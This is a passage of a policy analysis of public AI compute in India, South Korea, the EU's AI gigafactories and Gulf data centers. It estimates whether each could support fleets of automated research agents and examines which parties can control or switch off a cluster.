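A pool is a stock of chips that an administrator can assign to users, and a cluster is a group of chips linked fast enough to work on a single job. India's pool contains many clusters, most of them small. Eight of the 14 companies in IndiaAI's table offered between 1,000 and 1,232 chips each, often of several types. One of them, NxtGen, listed 40 H100s, 512 H200s, 512 AMD chips and a handful of others. Two larger bidders, Ishan Infotech and Sify, would supply their chips from Google's cloud.

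Research agents can work well in a pool like this, just as they could at the dispersed sites the UAE is considering. The age of the chips is a bigger obstacle. H100s and H200s are a poor fit for Kimi K3, so India would do better with a smaller model. The 7,916 H200s on offer could run about 7,800 DeepSeek agents in short sessions, assuming 70 percent utilization and the 1.4 agents per H200 in the test described earlier. Long sessions would greatly reduce the number of agents.

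Small experiments can also run at separate sites, but the administrator loses some efficiency. An experiment that needs 300 chips can't run on 30 free chips in each of ten cities, and code written for Nvidia chips often needs changes before it runs well on Google's or Intel's.

Large training runs are much harder to split. Usually, each group of chips processes different text and calculates how the weights should change, then all the groups combine their results before the next step. For a model with 519 billion weights, the size of Korea's A.X K1, these changes total about 1 terabyte at 16 bits each. A 100-gigabit line between two cities would take about 80 seconds to carry them once. A large run has many thousands of steps, and inside a cluster each one usually takes seconds, because every H100 typically has its own 400-gigabit link.

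Some training methods combine results only once every few hundred steps, which cuts the traffic by the same factor. This makes training across several sites more practical, but it may lower the model's quality. Mixing different chips also causes delays, because the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones unless programmers divide the work very carefully.

The largest training run India could easily do depends on the size of its biggest cluster, which is hard to infer from the official chip total. Yotta offered 17,408 chips, including 8,192 H100s and 8,192 B200s, but it might split them between its campuses in Navi Mumbai and Greater Noida. The largest allocation on public record is Sarvam's 4,096 H100s, which is enough to train a respectable model and is about a sixth of the low estimate of what an open-weight developer now has for research.

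### South Korea's purchases

In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea with 260,000 chips. The government, Samsung Electronics, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group each get 50,000, and Naver Cloud gets 60,000, according to *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit* (Nam, 2026). After Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, Korean officials met the company and said the plan still stood. Some people in the industry are less sure, because Huang often relied on verbal agreements.

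The government plans to buy 35,000 of its chips directly and get the other 15,000 through a new National AI Computing Center. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, says the government has already "secured" computing capacity equal to about 21,000 B200s and expects the rest by early 2027.

"Secured" apparently includes chips that were not yet running. *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (최, 2026) reports that the state spent 1.5 trillion won on 13,000 chips in 2025. Even if all of them had been B200s, they would fall far short of 21,000, so the minister's figure must include much of the 2026 purchase. That purchase cost 2.08 trillion won and covers 7,688 B300s and 2,016 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. The Korean companies Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice are installing these chips in their data centers.

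The state agency NIPA first opened the B300s to outside users only in late October, when it offered 480 of them to startups, universities and research institutes as a trial (최, 2026, *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원*). Each project could use 8 to 32 chips free for 43 days. NIPA wants to start the regular service in 2027.

The state assigns its other chips in roughly the same way. Cloud companies install and operate them, and the state decides which projects may use them. By September 2026, it had allocated 7,848 B200s and 2,256 H200s from the 2025 purchase to 215 projects, an average of 47 chips each, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*. The chips are newer than most of India's, and far fewer companies run them, so large clusters should be easier to form.

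Many of the Korean chips are idle as well. Telecompaper, citing the news agency Newsis, reports that only 51.8 percent of the 10,104 allocated chips were in use in September. In November a vice minister said that the 10,000 chips from the 2025 budget had arrived and were in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). The vice minister may have counted every chip that a project had received, while Newsis counted only those running jobs.

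A third figure supports the lower estimate. 남 and 한 (2026) report in *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* that 70 percent of the chips assigned under a government high-performance computing program ran at less than half of their capacity.

Research agents could use some of this spare time without taking chips away from anyone. An operator can stop an agent when the chip's regular user needs it and restart the agent later, which is harder to do with a long training run. The operators would need software that shares servers safely between projects, and reloading would take a few minutes after every interruption.

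### Private data centers

Both countries have much larger private projects, which headline writers often confuse with the public ones. Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver are to get 210,000 of Korea's 260,000 chips. If the companies' chips are as fast as B200s, they would equal about 480,000 H100s. Nvidia has also paid 1.34 trillion won for 4.13 percent of Naver as part of a joint data center business.

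In India, Yotta's cloud has more than 20,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, according to Nvidia. These chips are newer than the B200s Yotta offered to the mission, and together they equal about 50,000 H100s, so Yotta's private capacity may exceed the whole public pool. Yotta plans another 95,000 Nvidia chips in Delhi, according to Compute Forecast's *Yotta's $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India's AI Race*.

A government can still rent private chips. 최 (2026) reports in *정부, 민간 AIDC서 GPU서비스 직접 조달…공공 클라우드 개방 가속* that a Korean government data center in Daegu is arranging to use chips at Samsung SDS's private site in Dongtan through a dedicated line. This is the first time the government has taken such a service directly from an outside company's AI data center. Similar arrangements could enlarge the public pool quickly, though the state would have to compete with other customers and pay commercial prices.

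### What each government would have to take back

The table compares the public pools with the three levels of scale for December 2026. For the two kinds of research, it uses the low end of each range, which is 25,000 H100-equivalents for an open-weight developer and 1.3 million for a frontier laboratory. The agent fleet of 1,400 Kimi K3 agents in long sessions would need about 1,000 B300s, or about 2,000 B200s because a B200 has less memory.

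| Public pool | H100-equivalents | Share for an agent fleet | Share for an open-weight developer's research | Frontier laboratory's research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 38,231 chips | 44,000 | 10% | 57% | 30 times the pool |
| India, planned 58,000 chips | 66,000 | 7% | 38% | 20 times the pool |
| South Korea, 10,104 allocated chips | 20,000 | 23% | More than the whole pool | 65 times the pool |
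| South Korea, allocated chips plus the 2026 purchase | 48,000 | 5% | 52% | 27 times the pool |
| South Korea, full share of 50,000 | 114,000 | 2% | 22% | 11 times the pool |

The planned totals assume that India's new chips are as fast on average as its current ones, and that Korea's 50,000 are as fast as B200s. Both totals could be higher if the governments buy newer chips. The first two Korean rows leave out about 2,900 chips from the 2025 purchase that are not among the 10,104 allocated. If those are all B200s, they would add about 6,600 H100-equivalents, which would put the 2025 chips just above the level of an open-weight developer.

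Either country could run an agent fleet now without stopping anyone's work, if India's B200s are installed. The 2,000 B200s are a quarter of what Yotta offered. At the one-month price of ₹308 per chip per hour, they would cost about ₹5.4 billion a year, or 5 percent of the mission's budget. In Korea, idle chips from the 2025 purchase would be enough, though the state might have to take back allocations that projects are not using.

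Matching an open-weight developer is harder, and whether India could do it depends on how many of the promised chips exist. If providers have all 33,099 chips they committed, and the mix of types matches the table of bids, the 20,461 unassigned chips equal about 23,000 H100s. The government would also have to withdraw 11 percent of the chips IndiaAI has already assigned. Without Yotta's B200s, the unassigned chips would equal only 18,000 H100s, and the government would have to withdraw 60 percent of the assigned chips. Sarvam and the other model builders would then lose much of their computing power, although they are the teams most able to help with the research.

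India might run out of money before it runs out of chips. Renting 25,000 H100s at the one-month price of ₹134 an hour each would cost about ₹29 billion a year, seven times what the mission had received from the treasury in almost two years. The chips would also be spread across many small clusters, which would suit most experiments but not training a large new model.

The latest Indian tender could change this. If its 10,000 chips are B300s, they will equal about 25,000 H100s. Because the government will already have bought time on them, it could then reach the threshold without taking chips from current users. But an official explaining the tender gave AMD's MI300X and Intel's much slower Gaudi 2 as examples, and 10,000 MI300Xs would equal only about 13,000 H100s.

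South Korea is better placed. The 10,104 chips the state has allocated equal about 20,000 H100s, which is below the 25,000 threshold, but the 2026 purchase should add the equivalent of almost 28,000 more. The government could reach the threshold by reserving nine-tenths of the new chips for automated research, again without taking any from current users. It would have to decide before NIPA assigns the chips in 2027, and it would disappoint the startups and universities expecting them. If it waited until after that, the project would need 52 percent of the allocated and new chips combined, and many of those would have to be taken from people already using them.

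Neither country comes close to a frontier laboratory in computing power. Even if the South Korean government took over all 260,000 chips, including privately owned ones, it would have the equivalent of about 590,000 H100s, less than half the low estimate for such a laboratory's research.

The threshold for open-weight developers is also rising. If their compute keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, the low end will be 65,000 H100-equivalents by December 2027. Reaching that level would take almost all of India's planned 58,000 chips, but only 57 percent of South Korea's 50,000, if the chips arrive on time.

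## European AI factories and gigafactories

Europe has some of the largest public supercomputers in the world, and it plans to add much larger ones with private companies. Scientists and startups compete for time on the existing machines. Companies will own the new ones, and governments will buy a minority of their computing time.

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), in Luxembourg, is the EU body in charge. The European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members sit on its board.

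### AI factories and the machines behind them

An AI factory is a support center built around a public supercomputer. It offers small companies free computing time and help from specialists. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists 19 AI factories and 13 smaller "antennas" linked to them. Governments and the EU have put €2.6 billion into the AI factories, according to slides from EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026).

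The most powerful machine in the network is JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, which EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) puts at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. That is a little over half of India's public pool, but JUPITER is a single cluster and is almost six times the size of the largest block of chips India has given one company.

Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia GH200 chips. The GPU in each chip is about as fast as an H100, so the machine has about 5,400 H100-equivalents. It is a national project outside the EuroHPC network.

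These computers are too small for the most advanced models. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) describes the best AI factories as suitable mainly for "middle-range" models.

### What counts as a gigafactory

In 2025 the Commission announced a second tier of up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and planned to mobilize €20 billion of investment for them. The Next Web's *French companies bid $10bn* reports that the Commission received 76 expressions of interest. The regulation that provides the legal basis for the gigafactories came into force on January 20, 2026, and EuroHPC JU invited bids on July 30. By then the plan had grown to as many as seven sites in two sizes.

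| | Medium-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at opening | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site at opening | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site for expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The tender measures capacity in H100-equivalents, so bidders can meet the target with fewer chips if they use newer ones. About 40,000 GB300s would meet the full large-scale minimum. By 2028 builders will probably install Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips or something newer. The figures for the Gulf projects imply that one Vera Rubin chip equals about seven H100s, so a medium-scale site could open with about 3,500 Vera Rubin chips.

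Bidders may build more than the minimum, and larger facilities earn more points in the scoring. But the EU caps its contribution at the amounts in the table, so bidders need private money for any extra chips.

### Bidders and dates

No gigafactory existed in early December 2026, and EuroHPC JU was not yet due to choose winners. Bidding for the large-scale sites closed on December 3. Bidding for the medium-scale sites was due to stay open until February 4, 2027, because some governments needed more time to approve their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

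Each government had to choose which size of site to support. Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain chose large-scale sites, according to Agence Europe, so bids based in other countries are presumably for medium-scale sites.

The best-known French group is AION, which includes the technology companies Artefact, Bull and Capgemini. It expects to spend €10 billion on its data center, according to *French consortium to bid for EU’s AI datacentre fund* (Crellin and Marchandon, 2026). EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory costs at least €4 billion to €5 billion, or roughly €50,000 per H100-equivalent at full size. At that price, AION could afford about 200,000 H100-equivalents, well above the minimum.

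A Nordic and Baltic group wants to run sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia as one gigafactory, with another site in Sweden. Its members are Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). The tender allows this arrangement, but at least one site must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents by itself.

The Spanish group includes Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander and the Catalan government. In September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described the group as far from meeting the EU's deadlines. In Germany, Deutsche Telekom had still not decided in November whether to invest.

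*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) schedules selection for early 2027 and allows 18 months from then until operations begin. The first sites should therefore open in the second half of 2028 if there are no delays. Expansion could take another year, so they would reach full size in late 2029 or later.

### Who pays, and what governments get for it

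The EU can pay up to 17 percent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment. The participating states must at least match that, and the total public share can be up to a third, according to EuroHPC JU's slides. The companies pay for everything else, including the building, the electricity and the staff.

Under the tender, the EU and the states promise to buy computing time at an agreed price and pay for it only once the site is running, typically over about five years. The companies therefore have to finance construction themselves, using the promised purchases to reassure their lenders.

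Governments get computing time in proportion to the money they put in. At a fully built large-scale site with the minimum of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the public share would be at most about 34,000. The share could be smaller when the site opens. The EU and the states will together spend at least €400 million on the first phase, a fifth of the €2 billion that 40,000 H100-equivalents would cost at EuroHPC JU's price. If the chips are cheaper, the same money will buy a larger share, up to about a third. Governments would therefore have between 8,000 and 14,000 H100-equivalents at opening.

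According to answers that EuroHPC JU published before the call, the EU and each state decide how to use their own shares of this time. The companies sell the rest. For JUPITER, the EU and Germany each paid about half of the cost and split the time roughly equally, so there is no comparable private majority.

### Who may use the machines

AI factories mainly serve startups and small companies, which apply for a fixed amount of computing time for a particular project. When EuroHPC JU opened the factories to companies in 2025, its "fast lane" offered up to 50,000 chip-hours over up to three months, enough to run about 23 chips continuously for the full three months. Larger projects could run for up to a year but needed a fuller review.

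The rules for the EU's share of a gigafactory are broader. The regulation gives free computing time to public bodies, companies working on EU-funded research, and small and growing companies developing their own products. Users must be in the EU or in a country associated with one of its research or digital programs. EuroHPC JU's board can also write special rules for projects that are strategic for the EU or related to security.

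EuroHPC JU can also give free computing time to European teams building open frontier models. It selects the teams through an EU-wide competition, and public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe must be able to use the resulting models.

### Whether a run of research agents would qualify

The regulation sets conditions on users and the purpose of their projects, but it does not require a human to write the code. A university or government laboratory could therefore apply to run research agents as it would any other software. It is less clear whether the applicant could get enough chips for long enough.

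An AI factory would probably be poorly suited to continuous runs. On JUPITER's older chips, a fleet of 1,400 agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro in short sessions would need at least 1,400 chips, or more than 12 million chip-hours a year, which equals about 250 fast-lane allocations. Supercomputers also usually run jobs from a queue and stop them after a set time, often a day. An agent can save its work and restart, but a fleet will waste a lot of time if it has to queue again after every stop.

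Gigafactories would suit agents better. The law defines them as places for running large models as well as training them, and a contract for computing time can last up to five years. The public authorities can ask for an undivided block of chips for a very heavy job, such as training a large model. The operator has to provide it only on a "best-efforts basis", because it also serves commercial customers.

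The services that governments will buy also suit automated research fairly well. At first, 40 to 50 percent of the public computing time will come as high-level services, which can include access to ready-to-use AI models. The rest will give users more direct control of the chips. A laboratory could run its agents on the hosted models and use the remaining time for experiments, but it would need an operator willing to host the model it wanted.

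Keeping the research secret would be harder. The competition for open frontier models requires winners to share what they build, so a government that wanted to keep a lead would have to use the route for strategic or security projects. The tender allows sensitive work with both civilian and military uses, but it does not require gigafactories to handle classified information, so a secret program might need a different facility.

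### Criticism of the plan

#### Demand

The most direct criticism comes from Tim Höttges, chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, which might build one of the sites. He said in November that the tender would guarantee far too little use. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that Höttges had expected public customers to fill 30 to 35 percent of a gigafactory but now calculated 10 to 15 percent at most. Höttges also complained that operators would have to reserve 60 percent of capacity for the public sector, which he said his investors could not finance.

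The first complaint is plausible, because the guaranteed purchases at opening are small compared with the cost of a site. The 60 percent figure is harder to reconcile with the regulation, which ties the public share of computing time to the public share of funding and so implies a public share of about a third. Höttges also has an interest in getting better terms.

Deutsche Telekom's experience suggests that European companies will pay for good chips. Its Munich data center opened in February and had sold out by November, and the company is now doubling the number of high-performance chips there. Customers most wanted Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while another class of chip was harder to sell. But the site will draw only 20 megawatts after the expansion, so its success does not show that Europe can find enough customers for seven gigafactories.

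The gigafactory program is meant to reduce Europe's dependence on a few American companies, but Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that operators may have to rent to those companies to fill their sites. The tender lets hyperscalers sign up as "anchor customers", the large early tenants that make a data center profitable. They can run their own part of the site, and the services they sell there may be exempt from the sovereignty rules that apply to the rest.

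Officials say such customers can help a site open quickly and cover its costs. The tender requires bidders to explain how they will bring in more European customers over time, and it applies user screening to the entire site, including any part that a hyperscaler runs. These rules may protect security, but they won't free any chips for a government project.

#### Delay

EuroHPC JU planned to open bidding in late 2025, then in February 2026 or later, and finally opened it at the end of July. It later extended the bid deadline by three weeks, to December 3, for large-scale sites and by 12 weeks for medium-scale ones. These delays are ordinary for a public project that needs 18 governments to sign up. But if open-weight developers' compute grows 2.6 times a year, a seven-month delay raises the compute needed to match them by about 75 percent.

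A lack of funding could cause a longer delay. The EU has secured only about €1 billion of its planned €5 billion. The other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments have not yet agreed on. Without that money, the companies would have to pay for the expansion themselves or stop at the opening size.

EuroHPC JU responded to the governments' budget problems by extending the medium-scale deadline. Its two-phase plan also lets construction begin before the EU agrees on the later funding, but the sites would start out much smaller.

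#### Electricity

Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that EU companies paid two to three times the American price for electricity. This matters less for running AI chips than for making steel or chemicals, because the chips themselves cost so much.

With today's chips, a full large-scale site would draw roughly 100 megawatts and use 876 million kilowatt-hours a year at full load. If each kilowatt-hour cost 5 cents more than in the United States, electricity would cost about €44 million more a year, or €220 million over five years, which is 4 to 5 percent of the expected investment. The extra cost would reduce profits but probably not determine whether a site gets built. Höttges likewise said location and power were not the limiting factors.

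#### American chips

The gigafactories will depend on American suppliers for most of their chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to help secure the chips, according to european.cloud (2026).

The Commission has tried to reduce this dependence gradually. Bidders must plan to run European-controlled software within four years of a site's opening, and the tender encourages them to use European chips from the second phase. It does not require them to, because a site full of uncompetitive chips would struggle to find customers. According to EuroHPC JU's slides, operators who buy American chips must comply with American restrictions on their use.

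### Applying the three levels

JUPITER can easily run an agent fleet if the government chooses the right model. The 1,400 DeepSeek agents in short sessions would take about 6 percent of the machine if its chips performed as well as H200s, but the real share would be higher because its chips have less memory. The same fleet would take at least a quarter of the chips on Isambard-AI.

Kimi K3 would be a much worse choice, because it runs at least 43 times as fast on a GB300 as on an H200. All of JUPITER might therefore support fewer than 800 K3 agents in long sessions, though better software could raise that number.

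JUPITER's 24,000 H100-equivalents are just below the 25,000 that the smallest open-weight developers probably have for research. To roughly match them, the EU and Germany would have to give an automated research project the whole machine and stop all other work on it. Germany's half alone would provide about 12,000, similar to what Z.ai used for research in the year to June 2025. A project of that size could do useful work, but it would displace climate scientists and other researchers who have few alternatives.

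The gigafactories are larger, but they will open when the thresholds are much higher. The table compares the gigafactories' compute with what the smallest open-weight developers would have for research if recent growth continued. The comparison is based on the minimum sizes and on the public getting a full third of the computing time.

| Capacity | Date | Whole capacity | Public share | Needed to match an open-weight developer |
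|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | December 2026 | 24,000 | 24,000 | 25,000 |
| One large-scale gigafactory at opening | December 2028 | 40,000 | 14,000 | 170,000 |
| One large-scale gigafactory after expansion | December 2029 | 100,000 | 34,000 | 440,000 |
| All seven gigafactories at opening | December 2028 | 220,000 | 75,000 | 170,000 |
| All seven gigafactories after expansion | December 2029 | 600,000 | 200,000 | 440,000 |

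All figures are in H100-equivalents. Any gigafactory could easily run an agent fleet, but even if the government took every chip from the commercial customers, one site would have about a quarter of the compute needed to match an open-weight developer.

Pooling all seven sites would help a lot, but the public share would still be less than half of the amount needed. To reach the threshold, governments would also have to buy or take over much of the private capacity. A site as large as the one AION could afford would narrow the gap, as would slower growth at the open-weight developers. It is a strong assumption that these developers will grow 2.6 times a year for three years. If they grew 1.7 times a year, the public share of all seven sites would be enough in December 2029.

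Neither of those could close the gap with a frontier laboratory. Seven expanded gigafactories would have about a third of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and less than half of what a frontier laboratory needs for research today. When they open, the seven together would be slightly smaller than the first phase of Stargate UAE.

### What governments would have to agree for pooling

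The law already allows some pooling. A state can lend its computing time to EuroHPC JU, which then manages it as EU time, and states without a gigafactory can buy time at one. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, eighteen EU members have signed the joint purchasing agreement, which they could build on.

But under the regulation, computing time lent from gigafactories should go primarily to startups and small companies. A shared program of automated research would fit more easily under the rules for open frontier models, which let states contribute extra time, or under special rules for strategic projects. EuroHPC JU's board would have to decide that the research was important enough to take priority over the companies the sites are supposed to help.

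Each site will also have a public governance body, with representatives of the Commission and the states that fund the site. This body must approve any significant change in the site's strategic purpose. Using part of the public computing time for agents probably wouldn't require approval, but handing over an entire gigafactory probably would. Handing over seven would then require seven separate approvals, and the companies would still have contracts with their other customers.

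The governments would also need to coordinate their schedules. A large training run needs a big block of chips at one site, so several states might have to give up their time at a favored site for months in exchange for time elsewhere.

Buying out the private customers would be expensive. The EU and the states can spend up to €2 billion at each large-scale site over the main contract's six and a half years. That would rent all 100,000 H100-equivalents at a site for about 16 months at $2 an hour each, the going rate for an H100 in 2024. Newer chips may be cheaper for the same speed, but governments would still need much more money to rent a whole site for several years.

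Participating states would also have to settle who owns the results. The rules for open frontier models avoid much of that dispute by letting everyone in Europe use the finished model, but this gives each state little reason to pay more than its share. A closed project would need agreement on who could run the model and who could see the research. Lending computing time doesn't reduce the money a state owes EuroHPC JU, so a government would need to value the shared project more than what its own researchers could do with the chips.

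## Who can direct a cluster

The fifth premise is that a government can direct the chips in its program even if the owner, the operator or a tenant objects. Stopping a cluster is easy, and several organizations can usually do it. Making it run somebody else's research agents is harder, because that takes passwords, working software and people who know the machines, as well as a building and a power supply.

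### Six parties and their powers

| Party | What it can order or refuse | What it can switch off | Main means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Order people and companies on its territory to hand over equipment; refuse permits | Electricity, water and network links | Law, police, utilities |
| Owner | Choose who rents the chips; refuse to renew a lease | A tenant's access, if the contract allows it | Property and contract |
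| Operator | Assign chips to jobs; refuse a user | Accounts, jobs and whole machines | Administrator passwords, trained staff |
| Tenant | Choose what runs on the chips it rents | Its own jobs, data and encryption keys | Contract, technical access |
| Chip and software supplier | Refuse new chips, repairs, spare parts and updates | Online services that it runs itself, but not chips already sold | Sales and support contracts |
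| Supplier's government | Forbid its companies to supply or serve a user | Services that those companies run | Export law, sanctions, direct orders |

One organization can hold several of these roles, or different organizations can split them, even within one country. At a site under construction in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

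The operator's power depends on what the tenant rents. A tenant that rents only floor space and electricity brings its own servers and keeps the passwords, so the operator can lock the tenant out but can't easily use the servers. A tenant that rents cloud computing leaves the machines under the control of the operator, which can reassign them to another customer in minutes. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* reduces sovereignty to operational control, meaning the ability to observe a system, make and check decisions about it, and act on them within local limits such as power and cooling. This is close to what an operator does, so a government that owns chips but has no operator of its own would have to find one before it could direct the chips.

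A supplier has less control over chips it has already sold. Nvidia doesn't have to approve each calculation on an installed chip, and the software already on the server keeps working without updates. Even so, S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* points out that a technical, geopolitical or regulatory disruption can set off operational failures across sectors. Changing suppliers is also slow. iStart, reporting on a Stanford study, notes that a country that built everything on Nvidia's products would have to rewrite much of its code to switch.

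### How far the supplier's government can reach

The operator's home government can get access to a foreign data center through the operator. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement compel American companies to hand over data they store anywhere in the world. In June 2025, Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that it could not guarantee protection from American authorities even for data stored in France, according to ciphertalk's *Sovereign Compute*.

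Data requests are a mild use of this power. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman distinguish between watching what passes through a hub (the panopticon effect) and cutting a user off from it (the chokepoint effect). TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Compute Hierarchy* argues that computing is almost a textbook case of both. An American operator would probably notice if a ministry began running thousands of research agents, and it could close the ministry's account.

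The US government used a chokepoint of this kind on June 12, 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed the reasoning but said it was complying by disabling both models for all customers. On a shared cloud service, that was the only practical way to obey, as The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* explains. The shutdown evidently didn't last, since Anthropic had released a newer Fable model by October.

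A government running Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own machines would have lost nothing that evening. One whose agents ran on machines operated by an American company would have been more exposed, because Washington could send that company a similar letter about a particular customer.

### Three levels of compute sovereignty

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Zoe Jay Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford, is the best-known attempt to measure who controls AI computing. It separates three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that make the chips.

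Researchers took a census of cloud regions, which are groups of large, interconnected data centers that a cloud company offers to customers as one location. For each region, they checked whether the company offered AI chips and whether those chips were suitable for training models or only for running them. *The geography of AI compute*, an OECD account of the method, reports that a 2023 pilot covered six providers and found 187 regions in 39 economies. The later census covers nine providers with about 70 percent of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and the much smaller Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe.

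ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 cloud regions had AI chips, and that these 132 were in 33 countries. Only 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China 22 and the European Union 27.

Far fewer countries had data centers on their own soil that belonged to their own cloud companies: only the United States, China and a handful of European countries. Only the United States and China had domestic chip suppliers, and American companies supplied over 95 percent of the chips, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary of the study.

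The census is a good guide to which countries have a public cloud, but it misses most of the programs that matter here, including JUPITER, G42, Humain and Yotta, none of which is among the nine providers. It also counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with 100,000. The researchers acknowledge that smaller local providers may contribute meaningfully to their home markets.

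Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, look more directly at operators. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States and weighted each by reported investment. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but their share by investment value was 48 percent, and 56 percent among projects with AI uses. Chinese companies operated 5 percent of all projects by value and domestic companies 11 percent. Another 36 percent had no identified operator, so the domestic share could be much larger.

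Richardson and colleagues then estimate how much of the world's computing the US government could claim legal authority over. About 54 percent is in the United States. If American companies operate 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent, the total is 54 + 0.48 × 46, or about 76 percent. That estimate is rough, partly because Chinese projects are hard to find and the data end in the third quarter of 2024, before Stargate UAE was announced.

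A legal claim also doesn't guarantee control. The host country can claim authority over the same building because it is on its territory. The outcome then depends on which government can enforce its claim and which one the company obeys. An operator with most of its business in the United States will usually obey the US government.

### Stargate UAE

G42 builds Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025). Cisco supplies the security systems and Nvidia the chips. G42 also pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. It is less clear who will own the chips, because reports of the export agreements differ on whether the buyer is G42, Oracle or both.

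The Emirati state has unusually direct influence over G42 because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. The government could therefore get G42 to do almost anything in its power, including withholding the next building or the maintenance of this one. But OpenAI and Oracle are responsible for running the servers.

To get the chips, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to The Straits Times. It is debatable whether downloading a Chinese open-weight model counts as a tie, but American officials would probably object if the UAE took chips from OpenAI to run one, such as Kimi. OpenAI describes Stargate UAE as the first deal in its OpenAI for Countries program, which helps governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government". The Stanford researchers that iStart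 cites note that such deals can give a country better access to advanced models without letting it inspect or modify the underlying systems.

Abu Dhabi may soon have a financial stake in the tenant as well. OpenAI has signed several agreements there with the government, state investors and energy companies, and regional funds are reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A minority shareholder can't order OpenAI to give up its chips, but it might negotiate a larger share of computing time. It would also lose money if a seizure damaged the company.

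#### G42's plan to become a US company

G42 plans to become an American company owned mainly by American investors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which cites people familiar with the discussions whom the Wall Street Journal interviewed. A July rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), gives it a strong reason to do so quickly. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can currently receive advanced chips without a license, but that approval expires on April 6, 2027, and they will have to apply again if they have not become US companies by then.

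The effect on control depends on what "US company" comes to mean. Registering a parent company in Delaware would be quick and would give American courts and agencies direct authority over G42, but Sheikh Tahnoun could still control the shares. If American investors held most of the votes, they could replace the management. The Emirati state would then lose its simplest way of directing G42's chips, which is to ask Sheikh Tahnoun, its national security adviser.

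Even then, the buildings, the electricity and most of the staff would remain in the UAE. The government could keep some influence by contract, for example by reserving part of each cluster for public use before the sale. It could also keep the chips for its own ministries outside G42. Without a reserved share or a separate cluster, the state could no longer instruct G42 after the conversion and would have to persuade it instead.

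### A Saudi landlord with an American customer

The Saudi case is simpler, because Humain both builds and runs data centers and the state controls Humain. If Humain operates the machines it rents to its unnamed American customer, the state will be host, owner and operator, and the customer will be protected only by its contract and its encryption keys. The government could then reassign those chips without any American engineer's cooperation. If the customer instead rents the space and runs its own servers, the situation will be closer to the one in Abu Dhabi.

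A landlord that wants more customers still has a reason to honor its contract. Humain is looking for foreign investors, and a lender would hesitate to finance a company that breaks its largest lease on government orders. Humain could instead let the lease end and keep the chips, but they age quickly. If open-weight developers' research compute keeps growing 2.6 times a year, it will be about 119 times as large in five years. A cluster that matched one of those developers at the start of a five-year lease would have less than 1 percent of the compute needed to match it at the end.

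A better time to claim chips is before anyone signs the lease. Humain, for example, could offer a customer nine-tenths of a new building and keep the rest, though it would collect less rent.

### Private Indian chips with a public subsidy

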